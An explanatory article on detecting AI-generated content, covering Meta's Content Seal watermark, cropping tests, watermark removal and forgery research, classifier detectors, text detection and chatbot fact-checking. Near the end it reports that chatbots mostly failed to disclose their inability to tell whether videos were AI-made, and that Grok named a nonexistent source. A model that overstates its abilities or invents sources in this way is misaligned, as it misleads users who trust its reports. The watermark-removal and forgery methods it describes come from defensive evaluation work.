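Users can check a picture without knowing any of this. Meta's launch post includes a link labelled "Check Content Seal". According to the EBU, the user can drop a file onto the page or paste its public web address. The page then reports whether it has found the mark. In October, Tom's Guide published four-step instructions for readers who feel that a picture isn't quite right but can no longer rely on obvious mistakes such as extra fingers.

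According to Engadget, some previous versions of Meta AI put a small logo in the bottom right corner of a picture, but the new models, including Muse Image, add no visible watermark. If a Muse Image picture has no label or other clue, people have to use the detector page to learn where it came from.

In Engadget's July trial, the page recognised screenshots, which shows that it does not depend on metadata in the original file. The trial was too small to measure a miss rate. A detector that recognises five pictures out of five, for example, could still have a true miss rate as high as 45%. The Reuters analysis on GDN Online is stronger evidence about intact pictures. The page recognised all 40 originals in that test, which suggests a miss rate below about 7%.

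The older Meta AI pictures that the page failed to recognise may have carried a different watermark or none, and a threshold test would give a negative result in both cases. An extractor trained for one watermark generally reads another as noise, so it matches only about half the expected bits. Meta's Oversight Board had already criticised the company for "inconsistently implementing" watermarks on content from its own AI tools.

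The page correctly found no mark in these older pictures, which is also a very small test of false positives. Neither Engadget nor Reuters reports trying the page on ordinary photographs or on pictures from other companies' generators. Its false positive rate may well be tiny, as it should be with a sensible threshold, but no published test confirms this.

Engadget found no explanation for the page's daily limit on checks. The limit may control costs, but it could also protect the watermark. Someone who wants to remove the mark could alter a picture slightly, check it, and repeat until the tool no longer detected the mark. The limit slows this down, although a person with several accounts might get around it.

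Meta has a similar security reason to run the detector on its own servers. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* compares an extractor to a secret key, because anyone who has it can study how to defeat the mark. The thesis calls watermarks that anyone can read ideal for identifying AI content, but says that secure methods of this kind are very scarce. A web page is a compromise because it lets the public check a picture without receiving the extractor. However, outsiders then depend on Meta for every answer, and a newsroom with hundreds of pictures to check may run out of attempts.

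### What a positive or negative result means

According to Meta's FAQ, quoted by Engadget, a positive result means that someone used the Meta AI app or meta.ai to make or edit the image, while a negative result means only that this is "unlikely". The wording fits a detector with a strict threshold, which produces few false positives but more misses. However, a positive result is only as reliable as Meta's control over the mark, because someone who learned to add Content Seal to other images could create false evidence of AI use.

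A negative result lowers the chance that Meta AI made a picture, but how much depends on what has happened to the picture. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a recent picture came from Meta AI. If the page misses 1% of marked pictures in that condition, a negative result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it misses 55%, as Reuters found for heavily cropped pictures, the chance falls only to about 35%. It is therefore best to check the largest and least edited copy available.

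A negative result does not rule out that a picture was made with Muse Image in WhatsApp or Instagram Stories, because Meta has not confirmed that pictures from those services carry the mark. It also does not show that the picture is a real photograph, since it could be a painting, a conventional Photoshop composite or the output of another company's model. Engadget reports that Content Seal is not compatible with SynthID or C2PA Content Credentials. Meta's page can therefore give a negative result for a picture that Google's software would identify as Google's.

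A positive result does not rule out another company's model either. Somebody could generate a picture elsewhere and then ask Meta AI to adjust its colours, and the edited version would carry Meta's mark. OpenAI words the results of its own checking tool with similar care, saying that a signal indicates that its tools generated or exported the content.

The mark does not measure how much a picture has been edited. Examples of Muse Image's edits in Meta's launch post include restoring an old photograph, clearing fog from a valley, and changing a parking sign to offer free parking at weekends. According to Meta's FAQ, all three would give the same positive result. The restored photograph might still be a fair record of a family gathering, but the altered sign could get a driver fined. To learn what had changed, a user would need to find the original picture or a description of the edits.

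Finally, the detector doesn't check the caption. A negative result would be correct for a genuine photograph of a flood, but the photograph can still mislead people if someone gives it the wrong date or place. An AI-generated illustration with an honest caption misleads nobody, even though its result would be positive. The EBU recommends detectors for an initial check but still considers traditional verification necessary. In these cases, that means finding out who first published the picture, when, and what it shows.

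## What editing, removal and forgery do to the mark

Meta said in its launch post that Content Seal would stay intact in cropped pictures. Three days later, on 10 July 2026, Reuters published a test of 40 pictures made with Muse Image. Vyas and Davis report that Reuters checked each picture on Meta's identification page, both as generated and after cropping it to roughly one-third to one-half of its original size. The page recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 of the cropped versions (55%).

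### How much the Reuters test shows

The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate on crops like these runs from about 40% to 69%. Even 40% would be high for an edit that takes a few seconds on a phone.

Reuters does not say whether it measured size by area or by side length. The crops kept between 33% and 50% of each picture if it used area, or between 11% and 25% if it used side length. Area is the more natural reading, but the result would be less surprising if Reuters meant side length, since the crops would have removed more of each picture.

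The test covered one kind of edit, on a page that was a few days old. Meta may have improved the detector since then. The test also gives no false positive rate, which can be higher than expected. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, the built-in detector of every version of TrustMark found a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images.

Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that it had designed the watermark to survive common edits, but that heavy cropping might remove the signal. The launch post had not mentioned this limit. Heavy cropping is quite ordinary. Cropping a widescreen (16:9) picture to fill a vertical phone screen keeps 32% of its area, and cropping a 4:3 photograph the same way keeps 42%. The EBU counts cropping among the most common changes people make to images, so Meta's reply considerably narrows its original claim.

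Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies image forensics, told Reuters that he had not evaluated Meta's tool. He thinks watermarks can be highly effective while the signal is intact, but that cropping, resizing, heavy compression or editing may weaken them, depending on the design. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, compared watermarks to other security measures that help without being foolproof, and said that catching "only 90% of cases" would still be a great improvement over catching none. This is a fair defence of watermarks in general, but while Meta's page exceeded 90% on untouched pictures, it detected 45% of cropped ones.

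AI or Not, which sells a competing detector, ran a larger test with a similar result. Meta's page recognised 101 of 103 untouched Meta AI pictures, but only 36 of 102 cropped ones, or 35%. The company has an interest in a poor score for Meta, and it does not state how much of each picture it cut away. Still, the difference between its 35% and Reuters' 45% could be due to chance.

AI or Not's results varied a lot with the subject of the image. After cropping, Meta's page recognised 31 of 50 portraits and pictures of food or objects, but only 5 of 52 landscapes and other scenes. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may be because scenes often contain large areas of sky or water, where an embedder has to keep the mark weak. AI or Not may also have cropped the scenes more heavily, since a cropped portrait has to keep the face.

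AI or Not says its own detector recognised 98% of the cropped pictures. However, every picture in the test was AI-made, so a program that labelled everything "AI" would have scored 100%. A useful comparison would need to include real photographs.

### Why cropping weakens a watermark

Cropping removes some of the pixels that carry the signal. It also moves the remaining pixels away from where the extractor expects them.

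A simple correlation detector shows the effect of losing pixels. This is a simplification, because the extractors in Meta's open image watermarks are neural networks, and Content Seal's probably is too. Suppose the embedder adds either +α or −α to each of a picture's N pixels, following a fixed pattern. The detector multiplies each pixel value by the sign of the pattern at that point and adds up the results. The watermark contributes α at every pixel, or αN in total. The picture itself contributes positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total of σ√N, where σ measures how much the pixel values vary. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore:

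SNR = αN / (σ√N) = (α/σ)√N

Cropping an image to a fraction f of its area reduces the number of pixels from N to fN and the ratio to √f of its original value. The ratio falls to 71% of its original value if half the area is kept, 58% if a third is kept, and 32% if a tenth is kept.

The detector is more likely to find the mark after an edit if the signal was strong beforehand. To limit false positives to one in a million unmarked pictures, this detector must require a ratio of about 4.75. A picture that starts at 10 still has a ratio of 5.8 after a crop to a third of its area, so the detector will usually find the mark. A picture that starts at 6 drops to 4.2 after a crop to half its area, so the detector will usually miss it.

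This calculation assumes that the detector compares the remaining piece with the matching part of the pattern, but it normally has no record of where the piece came from. Pixel Seal's extractor, for example, first resizes every picture to 256 × 256 pixels. If somebody crops a square picture around its centre to half its area, the remaining piece becomes 41% wider and taller than it would be in the resized full picture. A detail of the pattern that should be in column 60 then appears near column 32. The correlation detector would compare most pixels with the wrong part of the pattern, so matches and mismatches would cancel out and it would lose the signal, even though half of the marked pixels are still there.

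Neural extractors tolerate more displacement because researchers train them on cropped pictures, but they have limits too. *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (Fernandez, Souček and colleagues, 2025) reports that rotating pictures by 30 degrees reduced Watermark Anything's bit accuracy from 1.00 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Rotation moves nearly every pixel but cuts off only the corners.

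### How Sync Seal tries to undo a crop

The same paper introduces Sync Seal, a Meta tool that tries to put an edited picture back into position before the main extractor reads it. Sync Seal adds a second invisible mark on top of the main one. Its own extractor then estimates where the edited picture's four corners were in the original. For example, if the original runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, a crop that keeps only the right half has its corners at (0, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

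Four corners are enough to describe a crop, rotation, flip or change of perspective, because a single matrix H with eight unknown numbers covers all of them:

(q_x, q_y, 1) ~ H (p_x, p_y, 1)

Here p is a point in the original, q is the same point in the edited picture, and ~ means the two sides are equal apart from a scale factor. Each corner gives two equations, so four corners give the eight the software needs. The software then reverses the change and passes the realigned picture to the main extractor.

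To train Sync Seal, Fernandez and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and distorted marked pictures, sometimes keeping as little as 30% of the area. Training reduced the distance between the estimated and true corners. In tests, the estimates were off by an average of 7.2 pixels after a crop to half the picture, and by 8.6 pixels when the researchers also applied strong JPEG compression.

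The table shows how several watermarks performed after images were cropped to half, with and without Sync Seal. CIN and MBRS are research systems from outside Meta. WMAR's first figure was measured with an older realignment method, and both of its figures are for a false positive rate of 1%.

| System | Measure | Without Sync Seal | With Sync Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | Bit accuracy | 0.99 | 0.97 |
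| WMAR (Meta) | Marked pictures detected | 79% | 92% |
| TrustMark | Bit accuracy | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| CIN | Bit accuracy | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| MBRS | Bit accuracy | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Realigning the cropped pictures restored most of TrustMark's lost accuracy even though half of each picture was still missing, so most of the loss came from displacement rather than from the missing content. Watermark Anything already handled this crop well, and realignment slightly lowered its accuracy. On the rotated pictures, however, Sync Seal raised Watermark Anything's accuracy from 0.50 to 1.00.

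Sync Seal does not help every watermark. Fernandez and colleagues warn that its errors can add to those of the main extractor, and that it needs extra computing. Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026) found in *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* that Sync Seal improved another system, MaskWM, but made Pixel Seal's payload harder to recover, even in unedited pictures. They suggest that the second mark may interfere with Pixel Seal's extractor, which was not trained on images containing it. Meta has not said whether Content Seal uses Sync Seal.

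### Why Content Seal did worse than Meta's open methods

Pixel Seal handles cropping much better in published tests than Content Seal did in July. Souček and colleagues report an average bit accuracy of 0.95 for Pixel Seal, 0.83 for Video Seal 1.0 and 0.77 for Watermark Anything across a range of geometric edits to Meta AI pictures. Pixel Seal scored 0.91 after the combined edits, which included a crop to half the area. That is about 233 correct bits, and a false positive rate of one in a million requires 167.

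A detector built on Pixel Seal should therefore recognise nearly every picture that keeps half its area. Keeping half is the mild end of the range Reuters tested, but the 55% miss rate across that range is still much higher than these results suggest.

Content Seal may therefore differ from the public version of Pixel Seal in a way that affects detection after cropping. Its pattern could be weaker, its payload shorter or its threshold stricter. Or Reuters may have measured size by side length and so cropped the images much more heavily.

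### Edits that change the whole picture

Changes to brightness or colour usually damage the mark less than cropping does, because the pixels stay in place. Pixel Seal's average bit accuracy after such changes was 0.97 on Meta AI pictures. Content Seal survived screenshots in Engadget's small trial, but no published test gives its miss rate after compression, resizing or changes of colour.

AI editing tools can do much more damage. Yao and colleagues tested five watermarks on 800 pictures each, with the mark covering about a tenth of the picture on average. One of their 55 edits used an image generator to redraw a randomly chosen area. After that edit, none of the five, including Pixel Seal, reached the researchers' reference level for recovery, which corresponds to a one in a thousand chance of a random match.

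Redrawing one part of a picture could damage a mark elsewhere in it. MaskWM was the easiest watermark to recover from unedited pictures, but its recovery stayed close to zero even when the edit was some distance away. The generator had processed the whole picture and slightly changed pixels everywhere. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the redrawn area, recovery of the MaskWM, Pixel Seal and Watermark Anything marks rose above the reference level again. MaskWM was also damaged more in finely detailed areas, where designers prefer to hide watermarks.

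This suggests that someone could accidentally erase Content Seal by using another company's tool to change a hat in a Muse Image picture. However, a mark that covers the whole picture should be harder to erase. On one set of photographs, Yao and colleagues averaged the results of all their edits and calculated the probability that random guessing would match as many bits. The probability was about 0.4 when Pixel Seal's mark covered less than 3% of the picture, which is almost no evidence of a mark, and less than 1 in 10²⁷ when it covered between 40% and 85%.

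### What a negative result is worth after cropping

Cropping makes a negative result much less informative. The earlier figure of 35% for a heavily cropped picture comes from a hypothetical set of 200 cropped pictures, half of them from Muse Image. If the page misses 55% of the Muse Image pictures and has no false positives, it will give 155 negative results, of which 55, or 35%, will be for Muse Image pictures.

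More generally, if p is the share of Muse Image pictures before the check and m is the miss rate, their share among the negative results is:

p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

If half the pictures a user checks come from Muse Image, the chance that a picture came from it even though the check found no mark is between 29% and 41%, given the uncertainty in the Reuters test. For cropped scenes like those in AI or Not's test, the chance would be 47%, so the user would learn almost nothing from the check. For untouched pictures it would be just over 1%, because the page missed only 2 of 143 in the two tests combined.

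After a negative result, the chance that a picture came from Meta AI also depends on how likely that seemed before the check. At the Reuters miss rate, a negative result lowers a 10% chance to about 6% and a 90% chance to about 83%. If someone already has good reason to think a cropped picture came from Meta AI, the page's failure to find a mark is therefore not enough reason to change their mind.

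People often do not know whether a picture has been cropped. If users had cropped a third of the Muse Image pictures in circulation as heavily as Reuters did, the page would miss about 19% of all Muse Image pictures. A negative result would then lower a 50% chance that a picture came from Muse Image to about 16%. The miss rate could be higher for pictures shared to deceive, since people may crop them on purpose.

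A positive result does not lose value in the same way, because cropping makes the mark harder to find but does not make an unmarked picture more likely to test positive.

### Deliberate removal

Yao and colleagues point out that any common edit that destroys a watermark can also serve as an attack, even if the attacker does not know how the watermark works. Good results on routine edits are therefore not proof of security. The October benchmark of watermarks and fingerprints also distinguishes between surviving routine edits and resisting attacks, and cites a proof that redrawing a picture with a generative model can remove a mark hidden in its pixels.

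The Meta Seal family includes WMForger, which Meta presents as a tool for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Meta researchers Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) tested it on the company's own Video Seal and three outside systems. WMForger estimates the watermark from a single marked picture, without access to the embedder or detector. It can then remove the watermark from that picture or copy it onto another.

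The researchers marked 100 photographs with each system, tried to remove the marks and measured how much of the payload remained. They also copied the marks onto 100 other photographs. They report bit accuracy, which is the share of payload bits read correctly, rather than the share of pictures that a detector would accept. For comparison, the table adds the bit accuracy needed for a false positive rate of one in a million, calculated from the length of the payload. The Video Seal threshold assumes the 96-bit version.

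| System | Accuracy required | After removal | On pictures with a copied mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal (Meta) | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| TrustMark | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| MBRS | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| CIN | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

After removal, average accuracy was below the required level for all four systems. It was no better than guessing for Video Seal but only just below the requirement for MBRS, so a detector would probably still have recognised many of the MBRS pictures.

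Removal also reduced the quality of the pictures. Their PSNR was 31.2 dB, which means pixel values typically changed by about 7 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. Two other methods, which redraw the picture with a generative model, reduced Video Seal's accuracy to 0.60 and 0.55, but changed the pixels about twice as much and invented new details. AI processing does not always damage the mark this much, since 99% of Video Seal's bits were still correct after the pictures were simply compressed and restored with one component of an image generator.

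A better design could make removal harder. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* criticises current systems as insecure and bases SNW on a secret key, for which it offers theoretical guarantees. SNW also kept its capacity advantage over Pixel Seal when the researchers tried to erase the marks with generative models. This is encouraging, but higher capacity does not mean the mark will survive every attack.

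A company can also store fingerprints, which are compact descriptions calculated from its pictures, and compare each upload with them. A fingerprint adds nothing to the picture, so an attacker cannot remove it as they might a watermark. In the October benchmark, watermarks and fingerprints together identified 69% of a set of attacked image copies, and the two methods tended to fail on different copies. To use fingerprints, Meta would need to keep a record of every picture that Muse Image generates.

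### Forged marks

When marks from Video Seal, MBRS and CIN were copied onto another picture, their average accuracy was high enough to pass a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million. Only TrustMark resisted copying well, with an accuracy of 0.61, below the 0.74 needed to pass.

Video Seal's pattern changes with the picture, which should make it harder to copy. This defeated a simpler attack that averages 100 marked pictures to find what they have in common. The averaged mark reached an accuracy of 0.91 for MBRS but only 0.59 for Video Seal. WMForger was more successful because it copied the pattern from a single picture. According to Souček and colleagues, Video Seal's embedder adapts the pattern to the picture, but its extractor largely ignores the picture and so accepts a pattern made for a different one. They recommend training extractors to reject such patterns.

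No known published study has tried to forge Content Seal. Meta's researchers described the weakness to forgery about nine months before the launch, so Meta had time to address it, but it has not said whether it did. Pixel Seal appeared two months after the forgery study, but the published comparison covers only edits, so it does not show whether the weakness was fixed.

A forged Content Seal could make a real photograph look AI-made. For example, somebody who wanted to discredit a photograph of police officers beating a protester could circulate a copy with a forged mark. Anyone who checked that copy on Meta's page would get a positive result and might dismiss the photograph as a fake. This attack exploits the general rule that a positive result is more reliable than a negative one. An attacker could also forge marks on large numbers of ordinary pictures until people stopped trusting positive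 results.

Forgery may not be necessary, because a trivial edit by Meta AI would put a genuine Content Seal on a real photograph. A better extractor could not prevent this, because the mark would be correct. The photographer could produce the original file, ideally with a signed record from the camera. The watermark and the record would then appear to contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines this problem with 500 pictures marked by Pixel Seal.

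Forgery poses a different danger when a watermark identifies authentic material. Meta's video system can use a watermark to show which camera recorded a video, so a forged mark could make an AI-generated video look like real footage.

### How a public detector can help an attacker

An attacker can use a public detector to check attempts at forgery as well as removal. The WMForger study assumed the attacker had no access to a detector, which its researchers considered the realistic case. The study may therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could do to a watermark by using a public checking page. Yao and colleagues recommend that future research test attackers who can see a detector's output.

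The risk depends on how much the page reveals. According to AI or Not, it shows either a green tick with the words "Meta AI watermark found" or a red cross with "No Meta AI watermark found". A percentage would help an attacker more, because it would show whether each change had brought the picture closer to the threshold. The yes-or-no answer therefore probably adds to the protection that the daily limit provides, though Meta has not said that it chose either for security.

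The limit also makes independent testing harder. Reuters needed 80 checks for its 40 pictures, and AI or Not needed 205. The EBU notes that journalists and researchers have tested Meta's detector less extensively than some older tools. Comparing many kinds of edit would take thousands of checks, which outside researchers could run much more easily if Meta gave them a higher limit.

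## Detecting AI content that carries no mark

The March report left open whether the AI Detector would check only Meta's own output or anything made with AI. A general detector would need classifiers, probably a separate one for each kind of material, because the clues in a photograph have little in common with those in an essay.

### How a classifier learns to recognise AI images

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, trained a classifier called MAFDNet on 6,330 pictures from 26 recent generators and 6,330 real ones. They chose real pictures with similar subjects, so that the classifier could not succeed by learning, for example, that castles are usually AI-made. They also saved every picture in the same format and removed its metadata.

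Without such precautions, a classifier can give correct answers by relying on differences that have nothing to do with AI generation. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes collections in which the real and generated pictures had different compression histories, so detectors learned to tell them apart by their compression. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in the metadata of Chameleon, a set of realistic AI pictures that researchers use for testing, and warns that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work in practice.

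The traces that a classifier looks for are mostly too faint to see. In many generators, the step that enlarges the latent into pixels can leave regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. To expose them, MAFDNet applies filters that remove most of the subject and keep the fine detail. One filter subtracts from each pixel the average of the 3 × 3 block centred on it:

r = x − Avg(x)

If a pixel has a value of 120 and its block averages 117, the filter leaves 3. Another filter shrinks the picture to half its resolution, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original. Others compare the red, green and blue values. A separate part of the network breaks the whole picture into coarse and fine repeating patterns and measures their strength in 16 frequency bands and four directions.

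The network combines all these measurements into one number, z, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. Training moves scores towards 1 for AI pictures and towards 0 for real ones, using the same kind of loss that penalises wrong bits when researchers train a watermark extractor. MAFDNet classifies a picture as AI-made if its score is above 0.5.

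On 240,540 other pictures from the same collection, MAFDNet recognised 87.3% of the generated ones and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the real ones. It has only about a million parameters. AIDE, an older detector that Ding and colleagues retrained on the same pictures, has almost 900 million and was slightly less accurate, so computing power is not the main obstacle to a general image detector.

### Why accuracy falls on new generators and edited files

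A classifier learns the traces left by the generators whose images it was trained on, and a new generator may leave different ones. Ding and colleagues tested 15 detectors as released, and most did little better than guessing. Three of the detectors, including AIDE, correctly labelled more than 99% of the real pictures but no more than 0.2% of the generated ones.

According to an explanation cited in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, this lopsided failure occurs because a detector trained to find particular traces labels anything unfamiliar as real by default, including pictures from generators not covered in its training. Retraining AIDE on the new pictures raised the share of generated ones it detected to 88.2%, but also raised its false positive rate from 0.7% to 13.9%.

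*REALIS* (2026) isolates the effect of the generator by comparing different sets of AI pictures with the same real ones. It measures the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a random AI picture a higher score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.867 on the validation pictures but only about 0.75 on those from generators that *REALIS* calls "Expert".

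Detectors also make more errors on unfamiliar photographs. When Ding and colleagues ran MAFDNet on two outside collections, its accuracy fell from 88.5% to about 69%. New generators cannot be the only reason, because both collections include images from some of the generators it was trained on. MAFDNet also wrongly flagged more real photographs as AI-generated, with 25.7% flagged in one collection and 47.4% in the other.

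The choice of training pictures can matter more than their number. *SSAFE* (2026) compares training sets by testing detectors on recent smartphone and web photographs and on pictures from 28 generators. A detector trained on 50,000 pictures from 35 generation methods caught every picture from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 but wrongly flagged 70.3% of the real photographs. One trained on a curated set of 10,000 pictures caught 94.2% of the GPT-Image-1 pictures and wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the photographs. With carefully chosen examples, a detector can evidently do well on clean, recent pictures.

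Editing is harder to overcome, because compression, resizing and blurring remove the fine detail that contains the traces. A slight blur, with a standard deviation of one pixel, reduced MAFDNet's accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and doubling the blur reduced it almost to the level of guessing. Developers can add blurred and compressed examples to the training set, but this cannot recover traces that editing has removed.

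### Tests on pictures in circulation

Two evaluations from 2026 used pictures that people had shared. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures from news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers accepted a picture as AI-made only if they had specific evidence, such as an admission by its creator or the original photograph behind an edit. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) used about 21,700 pictures from posts on X that had Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. Half were AI-generated, and half were real pictures with misleading captions.

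The table gives results from these tests and from *AIGI-26*. Ding and colleagues tested MAFDNet on two outside collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37.

| Detector | Pictures | AI pictures recognised | Real pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAFDNet | *AIGI-26*, same generators as in training | 87.3% | 10.3% |
| MAFDNet | DailyBench | 65.3% | 25.7% |
| MAFDNet | Treasure-37 | 84.0% | 47.4% |
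| Average of ten classifiers | *WildAIGC-Bench* | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| B-Free | *WildAIGC-Bench* | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| B-Free | *The Synthetic Media Shift* | 52.7% | 27.8% |
| RINE | *The Synthetic Media Shift* | 52.8% | 30.5% |

Success on older benchmarks was a poor guide to these results. One classifier that Yu and colleagues built averaged 95% on eight earlier test sets, where guessing would score 50%, but only 60.6% on *WildAIGC-Bench*. Part of the difference arises because *WildAIGC-Bench* includes photographs in which AI changed only a small area. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of these edits, and in 17 of those cases most of the 24 systems they tested accepted both versions as real. Somebody had submitted one of the edited photographs, with two parked vehicles removed, as evidence of having cleared a fire hazard, and none of the systems told it apart from the original.

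B-Free's two false positive rates are surprisingly far apart, given that both teams used equivalent thresholds. The photographs in *WildAIGC-Bench* mostly came with a credit or an editorial record, while those from X had probably been compressed and screenshotted more times. A single published false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a different platform.

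*The Synthetic Media Shift* also shows how quickly a detector goes out of date if it isn't updated. RINE recognised 74.7% of the AI pictures from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. Its false positive rate stayed fairly steady, which is consistent with it classifying unfamiliar AI pictures as real. Some Community Notes cite AI detectors as evidence, so the labels in this test are not fully independent of such tools, but any effect should have been to raise the detectors' scores.

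### Video and sound

Nvidia's detector combines its scores for individual frames into one result for the whole video. A 30-second video at 30 frames per second has 900 frames. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of real frames and its errors were independent, labeling a video as AI-generated whenever one frame was flagged would misclassify nearly every real video of that length. Averaging the scores avoids this, but it helps little when compression has weakened the traces of AI generation in every frame.

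Nvidia says its signals survive compression and re-encoding. The EBU got mixed results with the demo but gave no error rates, so its results neither confirm nor refute this. The tool is for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, and it checks only video.

To detect AI-generated audio, developers can train a classifier on spectrograms of recordings, which chart the strength of each frequency over time. A general detector would need to report results for sound and picture separately, because a genuine video can have an AI-generated voice.

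### Text

A page of text gives a detector much less to work with than a picture, which contains millions of colour values. One common signal is how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text and estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. The detector then calculates the average surprise:

S = −(1/N) Σ log P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here N is the number of words and wₖ is word k. AI text often has a lower average because the model that wrote it favoured likely words. A trained classifier can also use differences in vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure.

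Longer texts are easier to classify because their average surprise varies less. Suppose, for illustration, that human writing averages 3.0 and AI writing 2.6, that the surprise of individual words has a standard deviation of 2, and that the detector flags any text that averages below 2.8. With 50 words, the detector would wrongly flag about 24% of human texts and miss the same share of AI texts. With 500 words, both rates would fall to about 1.3%. The real improvement would be smaller because neighbouring words are not independent.

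Paraphrasing can cancel this advantage. If rewriting raised the AI text's average from 2.6 to 2.8, half of the rewritten texts would escape detection, however long they were. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) lists attempts to disguise a text among the main influences on detection, along with the model, the prompt and the method of choosing each word. It also points out that much AI text is partly human. For example, if a tool offers only "human" and "AI", neither label clearly fits an AI translation of a person's own essay.

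The same calculation shows why people writing in a second language may be falsely accused more often. They may use a smaller range of common words, which makes their writing more predictable. If this lowered a student's average from 3.0 to 2.8, the detector in the example would wrongly flag half of that student's essays, regardless of their length.

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* reports that a 2023 tool recognised 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. Language models and detectors have both changed greatly since then, so these figures should not be applied to a current product. They do show that a company with full access to its own language models could still build a weak text detector. Some developers can watermark their models' text, but detecting AI text without a watermark would still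 require a classifier.

### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot with an "AI Detector" menu entry could assess a picture with its own model, using visible details and general knowledge about the world, or it could call a separate detection tool and report the result.

Chatbots relying on their own judgement did badly in a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that NewsGuard's analysts made 20 videos of false news stories with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible logo. For each video they asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the video as AI-made in 38 of 40 answers, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31, counting refusals to answer as failures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes that the models were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and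 Gemini 3 Flash.

With the logo left in place, Gemini made no mistakes, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. The chatbots evidently relied more on the logo than on the footage. Grok attributed one video to "Sora News", which does not exist. The test included no genuine videos, so it does not show how often the chatbots would call real footage fake.

Gemini also benefits from having a detection tool. In five further tests, it correctly identified pictures from Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro, after NewsGuard had removed their visible marks. Gemini can check for Google's SynthID watermark, though Google told NewsGuard that it had announced this check only for content made with Google AI. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated, and the Meta AI assistant gave Engadget a similar answer in July. But the three chatbots in NewsGuard's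 test disclosed this limitation in no more than 13% of cases.

From February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about circulating claims, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro described real footage of a market fire in 2020 as AI-generated. Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

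Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a later test. Between the two tests, Full Fact had published articles on these claims, and it had already seen chatbots correct their answers by citing such articles. Google's retest is therefore weak evidence that Gemini could have recognised the fakes when they first appeared.

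Newer chatbot models have become better at recognising AI pictures. In October, Yu and colleagues gave eight general-purpose models only the picture and a standard question. On average, they recognised 51.9% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the real ones, both better results than those of the ten specialised classifiers. The best model overall, Gemini-3.8-Flash, recognised 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

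Their advantage comes partly from context. Another model, Kimi-K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. When Yu and colleagues cropped posts to leave only the picture, the general-purpose models' detection rate fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points, while the classifiers' rate rose by 5. The largest losses came on posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim. A chatbot may therefore do well on a famous fake but poorly on a plausible picture of an unknown person's kitchen. Some of the test pictures may also have been in the models' training data.

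### What a flag means when most content is real

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items and 5% of them are AI-made. Its detector recognises 90% of AI content and has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 450 of the 500 AI-made items, but also 475 of the 9,500 real ones, so only about 49% of the 925 flagged items are AI-made.

In general, if b is the share of AI content, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

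b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

If half of the items were AI-made, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Test sets often contain equal numbers of real and AI pictures, so detectors can look much more reliable in tests than they would be on a platform. If 5% of items were AI-made, only 11% of flags would be correct at the average error rates of the ten classifiers in *WildAIGC-Bench*, compared with 67% at Gemini-3.8-Flash's error rates.

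A classifier's score needs the same correction for how common AI pictures are. If a classifier learned from equal numbers of real and AI pictures, and its scores were accurate for that mixture, a score of 0.88 would mean an 88% chance that a picture was AI-made. If only 5% of the pictures it checked were AI-made, the same score would mean a 28% chance, and an interface that showed "88% AI" would mislead most users.

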